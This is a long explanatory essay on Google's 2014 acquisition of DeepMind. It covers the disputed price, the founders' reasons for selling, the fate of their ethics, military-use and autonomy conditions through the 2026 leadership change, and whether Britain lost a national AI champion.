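# Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind and the British debate over it

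## The sale in January 2014 and how Britain received it

Google bought DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence (AI) company, in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded the company in 2010, and it stayed in London after the sale. Google reorganised itself under a parent company, Alphabet, in 2015. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. Day-to-day control of Google DeepMind passed from London to California in August 2026.

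The sale drew little political attention in Britain at the time. It later became the standard example in arguments over whether the country had given away a leading AI company. People in these arguments can easily assume that what became clear later was already clear in 2014, so the date of each piece of evidence matters. Most of what people now repeat about the founders' reasons for selling comes from 2019 or later.

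### What Google bought

In January 2014 DeepMind had no product on the market. Its one-page website promised learning algorithms for simulations, e-commerce and games. Sources disagree on when the company was founded. Hal Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 profile for the magazine *1843*, gives the date as 15 November 2010, while newspapers covering the sale printed 2011 or 2012. Verne Kopytoff's *For Google, a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race* (2014) put the staff at around 50. The technology news site The Information had counted about 75 in December 2013, a figure repeated in Slashdot's *Google Buys UK AI Startup Deep Mind*.

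Hassabis, then 37, had been a child chess prodigy in north London, a designer of successful video games and a doctoral student in neuroscience at University College London (UCL). He met Legg, a New Zealander, at UCL; Suleyman was a friend from his school days. Their stated aim from the start was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. According to Hodson, Hassabis proposed a middle course between two approaches researchers had already tried, writing down the rules of thought by hand and copying the brain's networks digitally. He wanted to use the brain's general methods of learning without copying its wiring.

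The best public evidence that this might work was a December 2013 conference paper about Atari video games. DeepMind's researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program starts with no knowledge of how to play, tries actions, and receives a reward when it does well. Their neural network, a stack of computational layers, picked out features from the game's pixels and changed with each success and failure, so that the actions that earned rewards became more likely. Kopytoff reported that the system learned seven Atari 2600 games this way, without instructions for any particular one. This was interesting because a method that needs no special instructions for Pong might need none for tasks outside games either.

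In a 2026 review of a biography of Hassabis, The Spectator Australia said that DeepMind had not done "anything of note" by the time of the sale. That is fair about its commercial record but underrates the Atari work.

DeepMind's money came largely from abroad. Hassabis gave a talk at a San Francisco conference in August 2010, mainly, according to Hodson, to get a minute with Peter Thiel, the Silicon Valley investor who funded the event. Thiel went on to provide £1.4 million of the first £2 million DeepMind raised. Later backers included Horizons Ventures, the fund of the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing. City A.M.'s *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal* also listed a trust led by Elon Musk, the Skype co-developer Jaan Tallinn and Nick D'Aloisio, who was then at Yahoo. The Carnegie Mellon professor Larry Wasserman wrote in 2012 that the plan had sounded crazy to him until Legg listed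 the billionaires who had invested.

How much each of them held is unclear. City A.M. called Thiel's Founders Fund a small investor, but Liz Gannes's *Google to Buy Artificial Intelligence Startup DeepMind for $400M* (2014) cites sources who called it a major one. My Startup World's *Google Acquires UK Artificial Intelligence Startup* reports that company filings listed Luke Nosek, who had founded Founders Fund with Thiel, and Bart Swanson of Horizons Ventures among the directors. DeepMind had British founders and a British address, but Google bought part of the company from Californians and from a fund in Hong Kong.

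### What Google paid

Google confirmed the purchase but would not give the price. "We are not commenting beyond that for now," a spokeswoman told the news agency AFP (*Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind*, 2014). Every reported figure therefore comes from unnamed sources, and the figures differ.

Gannes, who broke the story for the technology site Re/code on 26 January, reported a price of $400 million. A wire report in Rediff's *Google to buy artificial intelligence company DeepMind* (2014) noted that Re/code had not disclosed its source for the figure. The Information soon reported more than $500 million, and My Startup World cited a person familiar with the deal who put the price at about £300 million ($500 million). On 27 January, The Guardian's *Google acquires UK artificial intelligence startup Deepmind for £400m* (2014) gave the price as £400 million ($650 million) and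 noted that the paper had corrected the figure that afternoon.

The exchange rate clears up part of this. A pound bought about $1.65 that month. At that rate:

- $400 million is £242 million.
- $500 million is £303 million.
- £400 million is $660 million, which newspapers gave as $650 million.

£400 million and $650 million are the same price in two currencies, while $400 million is more than a third lower. The first version of The Independent's *Google buys UK artificial intelligence start-up DeepMind for £400m* gave the price as "$400m (£242m)", which the paper changed about three hours later to "£400m ($650m)". Someone early in the chain of reports may have put a dollar sign where a pound sign belonged, which would explain the recurring 400, though nobody has shown that it happened. The lower conversion had already spread by then, and Imperial College London's *DoC Professor on BBC Radio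 to discuss Google's acquistion of "Deep Mind* still gives £242 million.

Later accounts cluster near the higher figure. Hodson gives $600 million. MIT Technology Review's profile of Hassabis, *Google's Intelligence Designer* (2014), gives $628 million in its subheading and £400 million ($650 million) in its text. £400 million is the best-supported price, equivalent to between £5 million and £8 million for each of the company's 50 to 75 people. That sum makes sense if the deal was, as Gannes described it, in large part a purchase of talent. Hassabis had hired in Britain, and in 2026 he recalled expecting to have the field to himself for four or five years because the country had "incredible talent that was being overlooked in the U.S." (Kamal Ahmed, *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower*, 2026).

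### Why the founders sold

The founders explained very little at the time. Hassabis said in a statement printed by City A.M. that joining Google would "turbo-charge our mission" of applying machine learning to society's hardest problems. The statement did not mention computers or money. He declined to say more to The Telegraph because, he said, Google had instructed him not to answer interview requests (*Demis Hassabis*, 2014). Frank Meehan, who had helped secure much of the early investment, told the same paper that he was "completely locked down".

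If a much later account is right, the founders had already turned Google down once. In *The Solution to Europe's AI Problem Is Hiding in Plain Sight*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson writes that Hassabis and Suleyman had lunch in Mayfair in 2013, months before the sale, with one of their backers, a local venture capitalist. They told him they had just come back from California and had refused a Google offer in the hundreds of millions of dollars because they wanted to stay independent. "Take the offer," he said. He pointed out that Hassabis was passing up $80 million for his young family while living in a north London flat, and warned that Google would otherwise poach DeepMind's staff and crush the business.

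Olson treats the advice as typical of what British and European investors tell ambitious founders, and as a cause of the region's weakness in technology. The investor had his own reasons for giving it, since by Hodson's figures the early backers made 5,000 per cent on the sale. The first refusal cost Hassabis nothing. The Spectator Australia's review of Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of him, *The Infinity Machine*, puts his eventual proceeds at $136 million. If both that and the $80 million are right, and his stake had not changed, the rejected offer was worth about $380 million. This is a rough inference from two recollections, but it suggests that holding out for a few months raised the price considerably.

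What changed the founders' minds? Later writers give several reasons, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Access to compute, meaning the processors and data centres needed to train and run AI systems, is the explanation for the sale that best fits DeepMind's technology. A program that learns by trial and error needs an enormous number of trials, and Google owned more machines than any start-up could rent. In *A Lost Decade?*, a 2024 essay for the AI Now Institute, which studies the AI industry, Matt Davies writes that DeepMind cited access to compute as a reason for choosing Google. He does not say which founder gave this reason, or when. In 2019, Hodson had listed computing power among the benefits DeepMind was to gain from the deal.

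He listed Google's cash flow beside it. He wrote that Hassabis imagined a hybrid with the drive of a start-up, the brains of a great university and the money of one of the world's most valuable companies. Mallaby's readers have also picked out money for long-term research as the reason. Drawing on the book, Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) credits Hassabis with knowing when he sold that the race would go to whoever could afford to stay in it. He may have known, but the article compares DeepMind with OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which existed in January 2014. The cost of training models like theirs has made the point look more obvious than it can have been at the time.

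Of the reasons for the sale, relief from constant fundraising is the least documented. It is plausible, because DeepMind had raised more than $50 million, according to a source in ETCentric's *Deep Learning*, and was selling nothing. Hassabis would eventually have needed more money to continue the research, and Olson observes that in Britain he lacked the access to capital that Silicon Valley founders had. Hodson, however, states flatly that Hassabis did not need to sell, because he had plenty of cash and had sketched out a plan to fund the research by designing games. Both accounts could be true if the cash would have lasted a couple of years and AGI was going to take decades. But if Hodson is right, DeepMind did not sell because it was running out of money.

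The last reason is Larry Page, Google's co-founder and then its chief executive. Some evidence from 2014 supports this one. Gannes's sources said that Page led the deal personally, and a few weeks after the deal he told the TED conference that DeepMind's technology was "one of the most exciting things I've seen in a long time". Hodson writes that Page's father had studied neural networks in the 1960s, and that Page had said early in his career that he built Google solely to found an AI company. Hassabis has since told Fortune that he said to Page that DeepMind might prove the most important acquisition in Google's history.

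Page's attitude matters because Google, by later accounts, was not the highest bidder. In the same Fortune interview, Hassabis discussed why he chose Google over a higher offer from Facebook (now Meta). A *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine* on the forum LessWrong gives Mallaby's explanation that Hassabis talked with Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, and turned him down because Zuckerberg could not see that AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. By the same account, Musk also tried and failed to buy DeepMind.

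None of this was public in 2014. The Information reported then that serious talks with Facebook had collapsed late in 2013 and that it was unclear why. USI's *Google acquires artificial intelligence start-up for 500 million dollars* (2014) cites a Financial Times report in which analysts said Google had offered the better terms. "Terms" can cover more than price, so this does not necessarily contradict the later claim that Facebook bid more. DeepMind was to stay in London, and the founders had asked for an ethics board to oversee the use of their technology. A founder who took less money for more say over the work could still call Google's terms better. However, the claim about Facebook's bid rests on Hassabis and on a biographer who interviewed him for more than thirty hours, and these accounts give no figure for it.

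### The reception in Britain

British newspapers covered the sale as a business story and took an interest in DeepMind's co-founder, Demis Hassabis. The Telegraph profiled him as "the secretive computer boffin with the £400 million brain" and counted him among Britain's most successful technology entrepreneurs. The Independent called the deal Google's biggest European acquisition and asked whether the technology would end up in robots or in Google's digital assistant, Google Now. On BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme, Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute discussed what the purchase showed about the progress of AI. The Economist's *Machine learning* raised the threat to white-collar jobs and mentioned the ethics board. This coverage treated the buyer's nationality as a detail and, if anything, a flattering one, since a Silicon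 Valley company had chosen to buy a business in Bloomsbury.

According to Davies, the government made no formal statement. Davies also searched Hansard, the official record of Parliament, for 2014 and found one mention of DeepMind. It came in the House of Lords on 7 July, more than five months after the sale, during questions on scientific research and development. The text is in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 7th July 2014* (2014). Baroness Wilcox, a Conservative, had asked what the government was doing to encourage investment in research. Other peers asked about antibiotics and about the danger to universities if Britain left the European Union.

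Baroness Lane-Fox of Soho, a crossbencher (a peer with no party) and co-founder of the travel website lastminute.com, asked how ministers would help science-based companies grow. Too often, she said, "our brilliant scientists are bought before they have had a chance to contribute". She gave the example of DeepMind, "our leading artificial intelligence company", which Google had bought "before it really had a chance to grow".

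Lord Ahmad of Wimbledon, answering for the government, pointed to research and development tax credits, the largest form of state support for business research. He agreed with her that it was important to keep "the best and the brightest in Britain working for British companies". The next speaker asked about departmental science budgets.

Lane-Fox had identified companies selling early as an economic problem. She did not suggest that ministers should have stopped the sale, and neither she nor Ahmad spoke of AI as a matter of national security. Ahmad's remedy, a tax credit, had little to do with her example. A tax credit makes research cheaper, but it does not supply the hundreds of millions that would let a company without revenue refuse an offer from Google. It was, however, the kind of remedy the government had readily available. Davies describes 2010 to 2016 as a time when ministers treated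 AI as part of the "digital economy", cut public investment, and supported technology companies mainly through the tax system.

The tone in Parliament had changed by November 2018, when a speaker in the Lords called DeepMind "one of the jewels in the crown of AI in the UK" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate*, 2018). By then DeepMind's program AlphaGo had beaten the world's best players at the board game Go, and the investor Ian Hogarth had publicly asked whether the government should have blocked the sale.

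## The conditions of the sale and what became of them

The founders may have accepted Google's offer partly because it left them a say over their work. They reportedly obtained three conditions: an ethics board would oversee the technology, nobody would use it for military purposes or surveillance, and DeepMind would keep running itself from London. Neither company published the terms, so the evidence for them comes from anonymous sources, a few answers in interviews, and Google's later conduct.

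### The ethics board

Newspapers knew about the ethics board at the time of the sale, but its legal basis stayed secret for five years. In 2019 Hodson reported, citing a person familiar with the transaction, that the two sides had signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the purchase. Senior barristers in London drafted it. It prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property, and it put DeepMind's core AGI technology, if it was ever built, under the board's control. Hodson's source insisted that the legal protection was solid, not cosmetic. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement, so this account rests on one unnamed source.

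Even if the source was right, the board was only meant to control a technology that did not exist. Mustafa Suleyman confirmed in October 2017 that the board dealt with the ethics of AGI, a problem with a 10-to-30-year outlook according to Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups*. On that description, Google could use DeepMind's existing systems in its products, or sell them to an army, and the board would have nothing to decide.

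Outsiders could not find out who sat on the ethics board. A Guardian article, reposted on a blog as *Deep Mind* (2018), describes how the newspaper asked repeatedly about the board's members and discussions and got one answer on the record, from Hassabis in January 2016: "We have convened our ethics board, that's progressing very well." Elsewhere he described the members as philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople, and expected to disclose their names "shortly". Three years later the names were still secret, though a second source told Hodson that all three founders were members. By later accounts the board met only once, at the headquarters of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX in 2015, the year before Hassabis said it was progressing well.

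After the sale, the agreement was a contract between a company and its only shareholder, and no regulator or member of the public had a part in it. The founders had the clearest reason to go to court to enforce it, but they would have been suing their employer while it still owed them money. Hodson reported that they were approaching their earn-out, the date when they could leave with their full proceeds from the sale, and that Alphabet had apparently pushed it back by two years. He put Hassabis's stock at around £100 million.

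In 2021, DeepMind's staff learned that a different ethics board, made up mostly of senior Google executives, would review their work, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). Today, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page, the Responsibility and Safety Council evaluates research, projects and collaborations, and two of the unit's executives, Lila Ibrahim and Helen King, chair it. Its work may be useful, and it covers existing systems, which the first board apparently did not. But the council is part of Google, and the founders had asked for a body that could deny Google control of a technology.

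### The attempt to win a separate legal structure

From 2015 the founders negotiated privately with Google for about six years, seeking something stronger than a contract. Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal in May 2021 that the talks had failed. The options had included a partial spin-out and the kind of legal structure that non-profit groups use. Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021) gives the founders' argument that no single company should control AI as powerful as what they were trying to build.

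As a non-profit, DeepMind would have had no shareholders who could sell it or take its profits. Google could have gone on paying for DeepMind's research and using the results, but only as a funder or customer, with no rights beyond those it had negotiated.

The difficulty was money, and the founders looked for some of it outside Google. By Hodson's figures, DeepMind billed other Alphabet companies £54 million in 2017, spent £200 million on staff alone, and lost £282 million. An independent DeepMind would have needed a backer willing to cover a loss of that size every year, with no date for when it would end. That backer would presumably have wanted a say as well.

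Google ended the talks in late April 2021. The published reasons are mostly inference. Fudzilla guessed that Google wanted to keep control of the technology, noting that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had called AI the key to the company's future. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* adds that Google was covering large losses and wanted a return on that money. These are ordinary reasons for an owner to refuse, and nothing obliged Google to give up an asset it had paid for.

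The founders had some bargaining power because many employees felt more attached to Hassabis than to Google. Hodson pointed out that Google would rather have them work for it indirectly than lose them to Facebook or Apple. That gave Google a good reason to leave the research programme alone, but a much weaker reason to give the company away.

### Military use

The best evidence for the military condition is an answer Hassabis gave in 2025. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) said to Hassabis that he had signed a contract in 2014 under which Google would not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and asked whether he had compromised. "No, I don't think so," Hassabis replied, and he defended the change of policy without disputing that the contract had existed. The contract's wording has never become public. Perrigo's account mentions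 military and weapons purposes but not surveillance.

In 2018, after a staff revolt over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, Google published AI principles that ruled out building AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. This pledge differed from the 2014 condition, although people often treat it as a public version of the same promise. It applied to the whole of Google rather than just DeepMind's technology. It also allowed more, since Google could still sell an army software for logistics, translation and paperwork, which a ban on all military use would rule out.

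Google may have broken the condition well before it dropped the pledge. In 2021, Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing agreement with the Israeli government worth roughly $1.2 billion. Perrigo writes that by the time of the 2025 interview, Google was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to the American and Israeli militaries. DeepMind had meanwhile said on its page *We want AI to benefit the world* that it had signed public pledges against lethal autonomous weapons, an even narrower commitment.

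Google removed the language on weapons and surveillance from its principles in February 2025. Hassabis told Perrigo that the world had become more dangerous and that democratic values could no longer be taken for granted. He also argued that freely downloadable models had put capable AI within everyone's reach, and that Google had something close to a moral duty to help with cyber defence and biosecurity. The point about downloadable models has some force, since refusing a buyer achieves less when they can get nearly the same thing elsewhere, but it is weaker for the very best models, which Hassabis conceded were still ahead of the downloadable ones.

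His claim that "nothing's changed about our principles" is harder to accept. He described the fundamental principle as a test of whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh the risk of harm. A ban, by contrast, is meant to settle the matter in advance, so that nobody has to weigh a particular contract when the customer is important and times are bad.

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini, its main family of AI models, on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. They feared that the models would be used for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, called the contract's restrictions "meaningless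 weasel words".

Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind, had tried to change the terms from inside. *Why I left Google DeepMind* describes a 25-page proposal Turner sent to Hassabis, with contract language and oversight mechanisms that specialists in military and surveillance law had praised. Turner also asked Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who had signed a pledge against killer robots in 2018, to use his influence. Turner resigned in June, citing the Pentagon deal. The need to draft new limits on military use suggests that the 2014 condition no longer had any force.

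Some of the London staff then turned to employment law. On 5 May 2026 they asked Google to recognise two unions, Unite and the Communication Workers Union, and they wanted to end the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military (Alliance News, *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use*, 2026). Recognition would cover around 1,000 people, according to Fortune (2026). Only DeepMind employees who already belonged to the Communication Workers Union voted on whether to seek it, and 98 per cent were in favour, according to the union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026).

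Google turned the request down and offered talks through ACAS, the state-backed conciliation service. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) reports that if the talks fail, the unions can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent body that can force an employer to recognise them. The staff can therefore turn to an outside authority with power over Google, which the founders' condition never provided. This is of limited help with their main demand, because compulsory recognition in Britain covers bargaining over pay, hours and holidays. The committee cannot make an employer discuss its military contracts with a union, though the employer can agree to do so.

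### Autonomy and the London base

Hodson writes that under the deal DeepMind was to operate as a separate entity, and that Hassabis always insisted on keeping it in London. No known document defines "separate", so the record of what happened is more useful here than the reports of what Google promised.

Google left DeepMind alone for several years, and by 2019 Hodson could find only one serious intrusion. In 2016 DeepMind had set up a health division, led by Suleyman, to build Streams, an app to warn hospital doctors when a patient was getting worse. Suleyman promised that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts, products or services, and he appointed an independent panel to review the work. One member, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017. People familiar with the event told Hodson that Bracken thought the panel was window-dressing, and that Suleyman scoffed at his request for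 the powers of a non-executive director. The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, defended it as more radical than Bracken had expected, because its members could speak openly.

In November 2018 Google announced that it was absorbing DeepMind's health division. DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice and said that contracts would move only with their consent and that Google could not use patient data for other products. The division's review panel could speak freely but had no means of preventing the takeover.

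The larger change came on 20 April 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, presented this as an effort to keep from falling behind. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than five months before, and Google had declared a "code red" over the threat to its search business. The merger ended DeepMind's status as a separate entity, but it gave its founder, Hassabis, more power, because he now ran Google's main AI research from London. Google later put the team behind its Gemini app under him too, as it announced in *The AI opportunity*. According to Constantin (2026), in *Google just moved its AI crown from London to California*, he demanded and won more control after an embarrassment over image generation in 2024. Anyone who replaced him would inherit this authority and could exercise it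 from outside London.

Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025) reported that Pichai had made Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, Google's chief AI architect in June 2025, and that Kavukcuoglu moved from London to California. He reported to Pichai in the new job while still reporting to Hassabis in the old one, according to Reuters. The British government signed a cooperation agreement with the lab that December, and the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* gave the lab's address as Mountain View, California. The agreement is voluntary and not legally binding, so it gave ministers no control over where Google ran the lab from.

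On 5 August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced a change of leadership at Google DeepMind in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis became the unit's chairman and chief scientist of Alphabet, while Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and the development of Gemini as senior vice president. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, notes that Kavukcuoglu reports to Pichai and that the unit no longer has a chief executive. Hassabis told staff that he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture", in a memo quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*.

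Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was moving to Mountain View and that the lab was losing some of its independence. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London and that the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu.

Much of Google's denial could be true even if the engineers were right, because Google was describing where people would sit, while the engineers were mostly describing who would make decisions. The reporting favours the engineers on who would make decisions. OODA Loop's *Google's AI shake-up boosts Brin as DeepMind's Hassabis steps aside* summarises a press report, based on a dozen people familiar with the company, in which Kavukcuoglu leads Gemini from a desk beside Google co-founder Sergey Brin.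 These people were anonymous, and some may have had grievances.

The sources also disagree about how Hassabis came to leave the post. According to the press report, executives grew frustrated with him. Two people familiar with his thinking told Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, that he had been handing over the work for at least a year, took little satisfaction in being a technology executive, and was not pushed out. Peers, in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, thought the news meant little because Kavukcuoglu was already running the lab day to day. If Peers is right, the move to California happened during 2025 and the August announcement made it official.

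Several August reports attributed the change to Google's poor position in the AI race, citing a delayed model and weak results in coding. They describe the pressure on Pichai that summer, but their account of Google's models is out of date because Google has since released Gemini 4. Google promoted Kavukcuoglu from within DeepMind to run the lab. He had joined the company in its early years and led the work on the Atari-playing system that made it worth buying, and he had since moved to California.

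### Why the conditions gave way

All three conditions eventually gave way. The lesson is that a seller's conditions offer little protection without ownership or legal force behind them, and the founders' six-year search for a better structure suggests that they saw this problem early.

The ethics board complicates the lesson, because a carefully drafted contract reportedly backed it. But that contract covered a technology nobody had built, and its legal force was of little use because the people best placed to enforce it worked for Google and had good reasons not to. Hassabis also publicly defended the change on military use, and a condition that exists for the founders' benefit lapses easily once the most important founder stops asking for it.

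In the sale's defence, DeepMind kept unusual freedom for about nine years, from January 2014 to April 2023. It stayed in London and followed its own research agenda while Google covered losses that few owners would have tolerated. This secure funding was a large benefit for a company that had no revenue in 2014. During this period DeepMind developed AlphaGo and AlphaFold, the protein-folding program for which Hassabis later shared a Nobel prize.

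The timing suggests that Google's interests did more than the conditions to secure that freedom. Google took the health division in 2018, as soon as it had its own health business to put it in, and merged the research groups within months of ChatGPT's release. In between, it had little to gain from interfering. DeepMind also had a protector in Larry Page, who handed the running of Alphabet to Pichai in December 2019, about sixteen months before the independence talks ended. The conditions may have helped by making interference awkward and by giving Hassabis something to point to in an argument, but there is no clear case of a condition stopping Google from doing something it badly wanted to do.

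Staying independent would not necessarily have kept DeepMind's technology out of military use. OpenAI and xAI, neither of which had sold itself to Google, signed classified-use deals with the Pentagon similar to Google's. Among the leading labs, Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products. An independent DeepMind could have refused too, with similar consequences, but given what Hassabis said in 2025 about working with governments, it might well have signed.

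## Did Britain lose a national champion?

People who regret the sale often say that Britain lost a national champion, meaning a world-class company that a country owns or controls and treats as serving its national interest. Matt Davies, in an essay for the AI Now Institute, noted Britain's peculiar position of boasting a champion that is mainly in London but has a foreign owner. Because the phrase combines several ideas, it helps to ask separately where DeepMind works, who owns it, who makes its decisions, and whom it would have to serve in a crisis.

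| | Before the sale | From the sale to July 2026 | Since August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it works | London | Mainly London, with many Californian staff after the 2023 merger | London and California |
| Who owns it | The founders and their investors, several of them foreign | Google, then Alphabet | Alphabet |
| Who decides | The founders, with foreign investors on the board | Largely Hassabis in London, as long as Google agreed | Kavukcuoglu in California, who reports to Pichai |
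| Whom it must serve in a crisis | Nobody in particular, though British law covered the whole company | An American owner under American law | An American owner under American law |

DeepMind was already partly foreign-owned in 2013, and the sale made it wholly so. The founders clearly thought this mattered. According to Axios's summary of Mallaby's account, Hassabis and Suleyman recruited the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards getting DeepMind out of Google.

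DeepMind remained under London's control long after Google bought it. A Bloomberg columnist wrote in *London’s DeepMind loss leaves a very bitter taste* (ThePrint, 2026): "Externally, DeepMind was a US takeover. Internally, it became a British one." The internal takeover gave Hassabis more influence over the industry than he would have had as head of a small independent company, but he was still an employee, and Google could move control to California without asking anyone in Britain.

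The crisis test is the hardest to apply, because Britain has not yet needed DeepMind in a crisis. In January 2014 DeepMind's best-known program played Atari games and would not have helped a government in an emergency. An independent DeepMind would have had no special duty to serve Britain, but Parliament could have passed laws binding the whole company. Parliament can still bind Google's London office, but the models belong to an American company, and the US government can restrict what American companies supply to foreigners.

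In January 2014 DeepMind was not yet a major company by world standards, so by the strict definition Britain did not lose a national champion. It lost the chance for DeepMind to become one under British control.

### The case for loss

In June 2018 the British investor Ian Hogarth predicted in *AI Nationalism* that governments would compete over machine learning because it would change their economies, their weapons and the speed of their science. He expected them to start protecting "domestic champions", his term for global commercial leaders in AI with headquarters in a particular country. Only the United States and China had any. He argued that because such companies paid less tax outside their home markets, other countries would struggle to raise money for workers displaced by automation. He quoted the investor Kai-Fu Lee's forecast that most countries would become economically dependent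 on whichever power supplied their AI.

DeepMind was Hogarth's main example. He thought Britain would struggle to find a better candidate for a national champion, and would be better off if the company were still independent. DeepMind had its headquarters in London when he wrote, so his objection was to Google's ownership. He asked whether the government should have blocked the sale, and whether it might still buy the company back.

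Hogarth also conceded that Google had been an excellent parent and that raising enough money to stay independent would have been "a tall order" in 2014. He thought the founders had probably chosen the highest-impact path open to them. Britain could still have lost out, because the founders were deciding what was best for their research, and nobody in the negotiation was responsible for considering Britain's future tax revenue or bargaining power.

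But the concession weakens Hogarth's case more than he acknowledged. The DeepMind he admired in 2018 had spent four years using Google's money and computers. If nobody else would have paid for that work, an independent DeepMind would have been a lesser company than the one he wanted back. He also hoped DeepMind would eventually become a non-profit international organisation, rather than a British champion, and treat AI as a global public good.

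Hermann Hauser, who co-founded the British chip designer Arm, has raised a separate concern about dependence on American technology. In a 2022 Register article, *Arm founder says the UK has no chance of tech sovereignty*, he said that Donald Trump had used chip-design software, which American companies largely control, to coerce other countries. In August 2026 he warned that Europe should not become "a technology colony of the U.S.", according to The Next Web's *Arm’s co-founder says AI will create more value than any revolution*. He counted AI models among the technologies for which Europe depends on foreign suppliers. Hauser was discussing chips, Arm and Europe in both interviews and did not mention DeepMind.

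His reasoning does apply to the crisis test. If British hospitals and banks came to rely on Gemini, an American government could threaten to cut them off, and DeepMind's London staff could not stop it. George Williamson, who heads the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, said in October 2026 that the country needs its own AI because foreign systems could be switched off (Stan, 2026, *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off*).

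Keeping DeepMind would have reduced this dependence without ending it. Hauser himself said there was "no chance in hell" that Britain could become technologically sovereign. A British DeepMind would probably have trained its models on American chips, or at least on chips designed with American software.

Ross Taylor, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argued in June 2026 that treating DeepMind as British had hindered independent rivals. Ministers have less reason to help build a national champion if they think Britain already has one. Computer Weekly's *UKtech50 2026 winner* (2026) treated DeepMind as British the following month, calling Hassabis's career with the company "a true homegrown success story".

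Under their December 2025 agreement, the UK government and Google DeepMind plan to explore a "Gemini for Government" offer, and Google DeepMind will seek to develop a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum. If it succeeds, a British start-up selling software to schools would face a rival that had worked with ministers on its product. The agreement states that taking part will neither help nor harm Google in competitive processes, but a company can learn a lot about a customer before any formal competition begins.

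Still, the evidence for Taylor's argument is circumstantial. Proving it would take an example of a British company that failed to get money or a contract because officials thought of DeepMind as British. Ministers have also begun to support independent companies directly. In April 2026 they launched a £500 million fund for home-grown AI businesses, according to City AM's *UK is of ‘marginal relevance’*.

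### How much of British AI research was DeepMind's

The most quoted evidence of Britain's reliance on DeepMind comes from a study that Paul Nightingale of the University of Sussex and James Phillips, a former Downing Street science adviser, published online in 2023. They examined the 100 most-cited AI papers from each year from 2020 to 2022. According to Times Higher Education's *UK science ‘smashed’ by US and China in priority areas* (2023), nearly 8 per cent of the authors were in Britain, compared with 71 per cent in the United States and 11 per cent in China. Without DeepMind's papers, the British share fell to 1.9 per cent, below France's 4.9 per cent and Germany's 4.2 per cent.

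Verdict's *UK's over dependence on Google's DeepMind harms its global AI competitiveness* gives the exact figures as 7.84 and 1.86 per cent. Davies's essay reports a fall from 7.2 to 1.9 per cent, which others have repeated. The 7.2 looks like a slip, because the Financial Times column he cites gives 7.8 per cent in the copy published as Today in the Markets' *World-leading?*. Several accounts describe the figures as shares of citations, but Times Higher Education describes them as shares of authors.

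By this measure, DeepMind accounted for about three-quarters of Britain's presence at the top of the field. In a separate count by the research-search company Zeta Alpha, which Verdict also reports, 11 of the 16 British papers in the top 100 for 2022 came from DeepMind. Nightingale called the dependence "a single point of failure". Tony Blair, the former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, the former Conservative leader, cited the study in a joint report in 2023. They complained that British enterprise depended too heavily on one American-owned company.

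The figures show concentration, but they do not measure what Britain lost through the sale. The papers count as British because their authors worked in Britain, but Google paid those authors. Subtracting the papers is also too simple a way to estimate what Britain would have produced without DeepMind. Had the company never existed, some of its researchers would have worked at British universities, and others would have gone to California or never come to Britain.

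Britain's top AI research also relies on DeepMind much more than the field as a whole does. British researchers published 14,279 AI papers in 2024, more than five times as many as in 2015, although world output grew faster, according to figures from the publisher Elsevier in Times Higher Education's *Collaborate globally to retain strength in AI research, UK urged*. No single company could have written most of the British papers. Richard Jones of Manchester University, quoted in Today in the Markets, thought that the 2023 study gave too little credit to the breadth of British research. He also said that a country can benefit from things that others invented.

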